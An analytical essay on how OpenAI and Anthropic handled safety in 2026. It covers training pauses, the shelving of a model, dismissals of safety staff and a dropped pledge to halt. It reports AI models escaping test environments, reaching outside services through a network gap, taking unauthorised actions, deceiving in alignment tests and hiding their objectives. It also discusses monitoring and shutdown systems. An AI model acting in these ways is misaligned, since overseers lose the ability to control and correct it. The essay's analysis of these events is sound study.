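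On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the organisations credible partners doing valuable investigations, but said the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers agreed the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

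OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz worried that the company was quietly retreating to a weaker promise. But OpenAI called the programme a first phase, so it may still widen access.

Employee-like access would be a costly signal of the instalment kind, since outsiders would keep finding things that OpenAI might prefer to keep private. A narrower programme would expose the company less because it would control more of what outsiders see. Rivalry with Anthropic best explains the timing of Altman's promise, and through the accord the government had some part in what followed. Staff may have liked the idea, but there is no sign that they demanded it.

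The promise had weakened somewhat within about nine weeks, while Altman was still in charge, much as the Superalignment pledge had within a year.

### The September pause

On September 20, a research model at OpenAI used a gap in the company's network controls to reach an outside chatbot while working on a question. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

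OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. It therefore lost whatever it had already spent on that model, as well as the eleven days.

The Associated Press, in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported that the training pause came just hours after OpenAI disclosed, on September 25, that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways while searching federal websites. However, OpenAI later dated the pause from September 20, five days before that disclosure. If that is correct, bad publicity can explain only when the company announced the pause, not why it stopped training. The timing test requires knowing when a company made a decision, but outsiders often know only the date of the press release.

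The incident is by far the best explanation for this pause. OpenAI stopped after its monitors caught a model doing something forbidden and its shutdown system failed, and no employees are known to have demanded a pause at the time. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but they had been doing so for weeks.

That also makes the pause weaker evidence of OpenAI's preferences, because even a company with little interest in safety would probably want to repair a broken off switch. The earlier likelihood example put the chance of a delay after an incident at 60 percent for a company that really preferred caution and 40 percent for one merely under pressure. On those invented figures, an observer who began at even odds would put the chance that OpenAI really preferred caution at 60 percent after the August pause and, if the two pauses were independent, 69 percent after the September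 one. The pauses probably weren't independent, since a company that has paused once and praised itself for it would find it awkward not to pause again.

OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. It would have had no reason to tell investors and customers this if it saw each incident as a one-off.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the November rules

OpenAI held back its next flagship model, though no public incident had forced it to. In September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time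 to meet its safety standards.

This was probably the most expensive of these decisions, though OpenAI has published no figure. The company had developed a model and planned its release, and customers had to wait until mid-November for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic could use those weeks to win business.

It is also the decision in which staff influence seems most plausible. Jain had signed the letter in July, and judging models against the company's standards was part of her job. Her team could show a bad test result to executives who had spent the summer dealing with the consequences of models behaving badly, so she didn't need to threaten to resign or argue on Slack. Pressure of this kind works through a company's procedures, so outsiders have no protest letter by which to date it.

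OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. The Journal's report described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks, which business customers would notice. Another incident so soon after September would also have hurt its business. Those motives make the shelving weaker evidence of concern for safety than its cost suggests, but still stronger evidence than a pause after a breach.

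During the September pause OpenAI had started to turn its emergency measures into standing rules. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, said that structured safety documentation should be required before the company continued any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hoped that these documents would eventually become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledged that matching the rigour of those industries would be difficult.

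OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, set out rules for the whole life of a model. EconoTimes summarises the main ones:

- Models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of the test environments to find weaknesses.
- A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release.
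- A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and also stops frontier research models if the system itself becomes unavailable.

OpenAI acknowledged that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases. It did not claim that its test environments were impossible to breach.

Most of these rules correspond closely to an earlier failure. The July break-in had shown that isolated test environments were not enough, and in September the automatic shutdown had failed. On the day the document appeared, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped testing environments, and that the state wanted a court order requiring safeguards. The threat of such a suit could have influenced what OpenAI published and when, but the suit can't explain the several safeguards the company had adopted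 months earlier.

One rule lets employees flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. This gives employees a recognised way to press for openness, but not the independent channel that the 2024 letter's signers wanted.

OpenAI then asked its rivals to accept similar limits. In a post by Altman, Brockman and the company, it proposed that AI developers show their safeguards work before they push models past agreed thresholds (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It said its own pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground. The proposal left open where the first threshold would be and what a company would have to do to pass.

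## Firings and resignations on OpenAI's safety staff in 2026

Before OpenAI published its November rules, it lost several people who had pressed for such measures. Around the end of September, it dismissed three employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases and is said to have coined the term "pacing". Within days, the man who had led the writing of its safety reports announced his resignation. The departures are an early chance to apply the survival test to OpenAI's cautious positions, although the result depends partly on why each person left.

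### Who left, and when

Safety staff were not the only people leaving, so the list includes some others whom OpenAI lost in 2026.

| Month | Who | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| March | Caitlin Kalinowski, head of hardware and robotics | Resigned over the Pentagon contract |
| April | Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles and Srinivas Narayanan, product and technology executives | Left on the same day as OpenAI cut back its side projects |
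| July | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Left after OpenAI merged its safety and research teams |
| July | Joshua Achiam, longtime safety researcher | Left in the same month as Heidecke |
| August | Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | Learned from Greg Brockman that her time there was ending |
| Around October 1 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety staff | Dismissed for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute |
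| October | David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team | Resigned, calling the company's culture broken |

The April exits had an ordinary business explanation. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* linked them to the company's decision to drop "side quests" such as Sora, its video generator, and noted that only two of OpenAI's 11 co-founders remained. Dresser had held her job for only eight months when Brockman called her, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. Counting only the safety departures could make a general reshuffle look like a purge of safety staff.

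The number of safety departures is weak evidence of a dispute by itself. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff and 15 percent left in an ordinary year (both figures are invented), it would lose 30 people without any dispute, and the table names only six. The seniority of those six and the reasons they gave are more informative.

### Safety moves under research

Heidecke told staff in early July that he was leaving, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired. He joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024, when his predecessor left to co-found Thinking Machines.

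OpenAI had just put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became Heidecke's interim replacement and reported to Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He said the reorganization would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches.

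That could well be true, since safety researchers who join a project at the start can change its design, while those who see only the finished model can do little except object to its release. But after the merger, the head of safety systems reported to an executive who was also responsible for research and might settle a conflict between safety and research before Altman or the board heard of it. Heidecke's exit can't show which effect was stronger.

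In his memo, Chen treated the faster pace as something for safety staff to adapt to. Less than three weeks later, he signed the letter asking for tools to slow AI development. The two positions are compatible because the signatories believed no company could safely slow down alone. Someone can therefore sign sincerely without their company changing its own schedule.

Heidecke announced his exit before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and before the letter appeared, so neither event can explain it.

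### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which handled catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a share offering.

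OpenAI denied this on August 18, when a spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability to improve itself all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts differ less than the word "disbanded" suggests. Both describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin complained in the original article that no single team now had an overview of all the risks, and OpenAI replied that one person, Jain, did. Jain also ran the rest of the safety work, so the arrangement may have left less time for risks that span several specialties, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to escape a test.

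The work the specialists could still do matters more than what OpenAI called them. About a week after the reported breakup, the company announced the test result that led it to slow Astra. Some of that testing had probably begun under the old arrangement, but the reorganisation had not stopped the company from producing an expensive finding about its own model. The Superalignment team, by contrast, had lost its fight for computing power well before OpenAI closed it in 2024.

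### The three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) added that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

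All three worked with people outside the company or on its most sensitive safety problems. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research. He had also studied why OpenAI's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Balesni had worked on the same investigation and was trying to get rival companies to agree on limits that would keep models' reasoning readable. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

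They gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they posted on October 8, and in separate posts on X.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety had called him into a meeting and told him that the company no longer trusted him. A guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while Korbak worked on it.

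Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, and denied ever sharing any. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, and he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing materials.

Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. Messages for both accounts appeared together, so she opened a sensitive one by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes.

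Balesni acknowledges sharing materials with outsiders, and Wang acknowledges opening the email. So by their own accounts, the dispute is over permission and intent, which outsiders can't judge without seeing the policies and the messages.

The three also denied being the source for a September 1 article in The Information about an Astra technique that might make models harder to monitor. They argued that the leak had damaged their attempt to negotiate industry-wide limits. They had also heard a rumour about a board-level memo, and said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

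### What the three recommended and how OpenAI answered

The letter went to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, all of which have some part in overseeing OpenAI's safety work. Korbak and colleagues did not ask for their jobs back. They made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and should not use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to limit auditors' access.
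- It should keep frontier models monitorable, and neither OpenAI nor its rivals should go ahead with developments that make monitoring harder while they rely on it for safety.
- It should reaffirm that employees may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and should state clearly how they may work with outside safety groups.

To support the second recommendation, they quoted OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called chain-of-thought monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

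OpenAI accepted the three fired researchers' recommendations but rejected their account of the firings. In a memo that the company said it had circulated internally on October 7, before the three went public, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. The leader added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). On October 9 the company posted that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

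OpenAI gave journalists a little more detail. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group. That wording implies contact with evaluators was at least part of the case against them, which partly supports Korbak's account of what he heard in the meeting.

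By then, OpenAI had not disclosed what information each person had mishandled, which rule each had broken or who had received the material. METR, which had dealings with Korbak, declined to comment.

OpenAI's public silence is little evidence that its case was weak. Employers rarely publish evidence against people they have dismissed, partly because those people might sue. If, for example, employers with a good case withhold the details 80 percent of the time and those with a weak case do so 95 percent of the time, an observer who started at even odds should raise the chance of a weak case to only 54 percent. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI also gave the dismissed employees nothing in writing. That is harder to excuse, because they already knew what they had done and could have answered a specific charge privately.

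### David Robinson's essay

Two days after the dismissals became public, Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had quit. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). TechCrunch's coverage did not connect his resignation to the dismissals.

Robinson argued that OpenAI had grown by trial and error. The company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, which it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing with the power of the systems, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers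 of protection that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was strengthening the security of its testing, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The spokesperson also said OpenAI would "pause training or hold back models" when it needed to slow down.

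The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra support that last statement. The pause only partly answers Robinson, because OpenAI paused after a failure, which is how trial and error works. Holding back Astra before release is a better answer, as is OpenAI's September document on safety cases, a method borrowed from aviation and nuclear power. Robinson would presumably have objected that a company can adopt an industry's paperwork without hiring anyone who has worked in that industry.

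Robinson also described his colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices, and blamed the rush from one launch to the next. He thought he might have done better to stay and fight for changes to staffing and culture, but wrote that they were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He concluded that much of the remedy would have to come from outside, through stronger incentives for safety.

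Robinson's account doesn't easily fit a theory in which a company gives in to its safety staff. He describes people who shared a concern but had no time to turn it into a demand, rather than executives who rejected a demand or made a concession and later withdrew it. He is only one former employee, and he acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm, but he had read more of OpenAI's safety evidence than almost anyone outside its leadership.

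### A dispute among the leaders

A November headline in The Information described Brockman as pushing OpenAI towards cybersecurity "and a showdown over AI safety". If this is right, the disagreement reached the top of the company and was more complicated than the usual account of cautious researchers facing commercial executives.

A push into cybersecurity could easily cause such a dispute. OpenAI slowed Astra in August because of much the same skills that make a model valuable to companies defending their networks. An executive who wanted to sell those skills would have reason to want the tests finished quickly.

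Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks across the industry, so it would be going too far to conclude that he opposed safety rules. Executives can agree on a rule and still disagree about what it requires of their own product.

### Retaliation, enforcement, failed voice or turnover

Critics immediately called the dismissals retaliation. One campaigner said Altman was calling for slower development while "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026). As a precedent, The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had looked for a pretext to fire him after he sent the board a memo about the company's poor security. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises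 this account but warns that it is only one side of the story.

The suddenness of the 2026 dismissals and the kind of work the three did also favour this explanation, but several facts count against it. Pachocki, Chen and Jain had all signed the July letter, so supporting pacing was unlikely to be grounds for dismissal. Korbak says the head of safety dismissed him. Jain held that post and had said publicly only days earlier that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's standards. If OpenAI had wanted to get rid of inconvenient ideas, it would also have had little reason to endorse the three employees' recommendations, unless it thought that endorsing them would do it no harm.

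OpenAI says it dismissed Wang to enforce its confidentiality rules. It had good reasons to enforce them strictly that autumn, because information about Astra had leaked and it was tightening security after the break-in. The best evidence for or against this explanation would be how OpenAI had treated other employees who did similar things, but no such comparison is public. If it had previously only warned a product engineer for opening the wrong email, for example, dismissing Wang for the same thing would look selective.

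The letter suggests something between retaliation and routine enforcement. Korbak and colleagues complained that conduct considered normal in September had become grounds for dismissal. OpenAI may have adopted a stricter standard after the leak and applied it to people whose jobs required them to talk to outsiders, without meaning to punish anyone for caring about safety. This is probably the most natural explanation for Korbak's and Balesni's cases, though it does not fit Wang's, which involved an inbox. Other employees might still react much as they would to deliberate punishment, because a researcher who can't tell what the rule is will avoid calling METR.

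Hirschman's account of exit applies to people who chose to leave, so it doesn't cover the three dismissals. It fits Kalinowski fairly well, since she left over a decision OpenAI had already made. It fits Robinson less well because he left without much chance to push for change from inside the company. Unrelated turnover explains the April exits and Dresser's removal, and it may explain some of the July events.

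### The commitments since then

Korbak, Wang and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR or give outside auditors much less access. About six weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member. But the agreements gave less access than Altman had promised. The dismissals may not have caused this shortfall. If OpenAI's leaders were worried about how much its staff were telling evaluators, that worry could have led them both to dismiss the three and to write narrower agreements.

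OpenAI also continued the safety-case work after Wang left, including mandatory safety reviews in its November rules. A wish to keep her team happy wouldn't explain why the company kept tightening its rules after her departure, but outside pressure could, since lawmakers were watching closely and California was suing by then.

Outsiders can't easily check the promise to keep models monitorable, because AI companies treat the design of their models as a trade secret. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendation, but that agreement didn't commit it to any particular limit. If its researchers found a design that made a model more capable but its reasoning harder to read, OpenAI would have to forgo the added capability to keep the promise, and two of the people best placed to object to such a design no longer work there.

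The November procedure for flagging safety incidents does not specify what a researcher in Korbak's position may include in an email to METR.

Two months is a short time to judge any of this, and many people who agreed with the three stayed at OpenAI. According to their letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier". Under the bargaining model, losing a handful out of nearly 400 should change little unless the others become afraid to speak. One sign of such fear would be a new staff letter with a much smaller share of named signers than the three quarters who gave their names in July.

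## Anthropic: a dropped pledge, a resignation and a delayed model

Anthropic is the frontier company most likely to have a coherent preference for caution. It kept its two limits on military use when the Pentagon threatened its business, and its employees signed the July letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. But in February 2026 it withdrew the best-known promise in its safety framework. Any single aim attributed to Anthropic has to explain both why it kept the limits and why it withdrew the promise.

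### The promise to halt

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from 2023, the company promised to stop training an AI system, and not to deploy it, if it couldn't guarantee proper safeguards, according to Futurism. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, records the old rule in its changelog as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That rule applied whatever other companies did. The new promises to delay depend on competitors:

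- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If every competitor near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay for as long as it needs to match their safety.
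- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Here, a highly capable model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace from 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic did not promise to delay if several companies reach that level at about the same time and at least one of them is careless. That case worries most people, and it is also the most likely, since Amodei wrote in November that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

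Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reported.

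The image comes from the *Odyssey*, and it better supports the critics' case. Odysseus had his crew tie him up because he expected to want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A promise to halt is useful for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it removed the rule before it had been forced to stop. Its leaders already knew in 2023 that they had competitors. The difference by 2026 was that models were getting close to the thresholds, which made it more likely that the promise would require a halt. Futurism compared the change with OpenAI's drift away from its founding principles.

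In Anthropic's defence, a company that no longer intends to keep a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to break it later. The new version also adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some cases, submit it to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The revision lets Anthropic justify going ahead by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous, but if its case depends heavily on that argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Other reports need approval only from the chief executive and one designated officer.

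But these duties mostly concern what Anthropic discloses. It described the safety goals in its new roadmap as "not hard commitments" and kept revising the framework. By July 8 the latest version was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The promise fails the survival test even though the people behind it, Amodei and Kaplan, were among Anthropic's leaders both when the company made it and when the company withdrew it. No staff are known to have demanded the weaker rule, and safety staff are unlikely to have asked for it, so it wasn't a concession to them.

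Staff reaction is harder to trace. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, about two weeks before the new version took effect. In a farewell letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including within the company, but he didn't single out the framework. He may have known the change was coming, but the dates alone don't show that he resigned in protest against it.

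On the day the new version took effect, Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use, and two days later Amodei refused. Anthropic had dropped a promise that had constrained it little, then kept two limits that could cost it billions of dollars. Both decisions would make sense for a company that wanted above all to stay at the frontier, and to be as careful as that allowed. Anthropic would lose revenue by refusing the Pentagon, but it could go on training Claude at full speed. If it had halted training while its competitors continued, it would have fallen behind.

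### Jacob Coxon resigns

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 7, he announced on social media that he was leaving, and wrote of both employers, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

Coxon made different charges against the two companies, Nolan reported. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If Coxon is right, better information might change OpenAI's behaviour but would do little to change Anthropic's, because its staff already understand the danger.

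Most earlier resignations with warnings like this were at OpenAI. Unusually, people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

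Samuel Marks, the head of Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He said they keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

In Hirschman's terms, Coxon used exit and the other two used voice, and his departure gave them the occasion to speak. They had some written protection. In its February framework, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to stop anyone from disclosing that such terms existed. OpenAI's exit agreement contained both restrictions until 2024. Outsiders can therefore infer more from what Anthropic's staff say, and from their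 silence, than they could from OpenAI's staff in those years.

Hubinger's estimate is less of an outlier than it sounds. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10 percent chance that humans losing control of advanced AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, though the survey question didn't ask about the next ten years.

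### Concern that rises with rank

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This differs from the usual account of internal pressure, in which worried researchers push against executives who would rather sell products.

In the earlier bargaining example, words and policy differed because leaders wanted less restraint than safety-minded staff did. If both groups want the same amount of restraint, words and policy should match, however the groups divide their influence. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all describe a company whose policy is much less cautious than its fears would warrant. If Marks is right about the leaders, disagreement inside Anthropic can't explain that gap. The explanation would have to be competition, or the leaders' belief that racing is the careful choice.

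Marks's impression isn't based on a survey, and it might be true for more ordinary reasons. Senior employees tend to have joined early, when Anthropic was small and attracted people who already feared AI. As it grew, it presumably hired many engineers who just wanted a good job. Senior people may also feel safer saying what they think. Still, some public evidence supports the impression. Five co-founders signed the July letter, while about nine in ten employees did not. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

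A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used hypothetical numbers to explain how people with such fears could go on building. If there is about an 80 percent chance that things go well when Anthropic builds superintelligent AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone looks like a bad bet.

The advantage is smaller than it first appears, because Anthropic can race and still lose. If it has a one in three chance of finishing first, racing raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 percent to about 67 percent. But racing may also make its rivals hurry, and if that lowers the chance by more than 7 points, Anthropic would do better to stop. Whether racing helps therefore depends largely on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, which outsiders can't measure. Amodei acknowledged this effect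 in the November essay, writing that being ahead lets Anthropic pull others towards better practices "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

A person can therefore sincerely fear extinction from AI and still be unwilling to slow down. Someone who fears AI greatly but has little trust in competitors could want to train faster than a colleague who is only mildly worried.

### What Anthropic had done before Coxon left

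Amodei published the first pacing essay within five days of Coxon's post. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) covered it on September 12. On those dates alone, the essay looks like a reply to an embarrassing resignation.

But Anthropic had taken much the same position three months earlier, before the staff letter that it later endorsed. It wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. It also said its research institute would help build the systems for doing so, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

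The June statement also came at an awkward time, three days after Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed for a share offering. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some researchers suspected the company of exaggerating what its systems could do. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thought there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Anthropic didn't answer the magazine's questions about how its proposed brake would work. Asking for an option that nobody expects to exist soon commits Anthropic to very little, so the June statement is better evidence of when the company took its position than of how much it would give up for it.

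From April, Anthropic also shifted about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Fortune (2026). It later cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and built a system that monitors a model's actions, blocks anything resembling an escape from a test environment and alerts a person. Product teams stopped developing new features, and the company set security criteria that each reassigned team had to meet before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pretraining researchers also worked on safeguards and security.

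Exit criteria are a good idea, since without them a team can return just because its managers have lost patience. OpenAI gave no measurable standard for ending its pause in August.

The training pause itself is weaker evidence, because Anthropic ordered it after finding that its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking skills. As with OpenAI's pauses, almost any company might have stopped at that point.

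So Coxon's resignation can't have caused Anthropic's interest in slowing down, its reassignments or its first pause. It may have affected when the essay was published, or made Amodei more willing to offer something concrete.

### The first pacing essay

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought companies should pursue "very carefully, if at all". The other was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He asked every frontier company to behave as if the incident had happened to it, and said that Anthropic had experienced milder incidents.

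He also explained that he had rejected a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so there was nothing useful to do with extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

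This is a reasonable account of a person changing his mind because the facts changed, and he doesn't mention staff in either reason. He might also have left them out if he were responding to restless employees, but the June statement gives us less need to assume that he was.

Anthropic would take only one of his three steps on its own, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Limiting the speed of progress needed other companies and the support of democratic governments, and the last step needed authoritarian governments too. This closely matches the February framework, in which Anthropic also promised to be open on its own but to show restraint only if others joined.

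### What Anthropic told investors

A share prospectus is a good place to apply the consistency test, since its readers want profits. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's October filing, which ran to roughly 300 pages. The risks included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan noted that Anthropic acknowledged concern about such risks "within our organization". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as Meta's had when it went public.

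The length of the warnings proves little, because a company that warns investors about a danger is harder to sue if it happens, so lawyers include every danger they can think of. The remark about concern inside the organisation may also be there for legal protection. Seven weeks earlier, Hubinger had said publicly that people at Anthropic believed AI could kill everyone, and the lawyers may have wanted to prevent shareholders from claiming they hadn't been told.

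Some of the details are more informative because they make the company less appealing to investors. Anthropic told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. It said that misaligned models could undermine that work or plant flaws in later models. It also said that models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This is consistent with what Marks and Hubinger had written for a very different audience. Nolan also lists Amodei's personal reputation among the risks, which fits a company whose caution depends heavily on one man.

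The filing disclosed much less about slowing down. Mowshowitz read it as describing a core business plan of "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that companies should perhaps not pursue recursive self-improvement at all.

In November he offered a way to reconcile the two by describing a range, from ordinary uses of AI in research to models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He said no company should do the last of these, "full RSI", but he didn't rule out the rest. Anthropic could then promote most of the range to investors and still warn the public about the far end. The distinction is sensible, since nobody thinks it's dangerous to have a model clean up training data. But "closing the loop" is an odd way to describe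 stopping short of full RSI, and investors and the public would probably understand Anthropic's plans differently.

### The November delay

Anthropic's shares began trading in November. On November 30 Amodei published the second essay and announced three restraints that applied to Anthropic alone.

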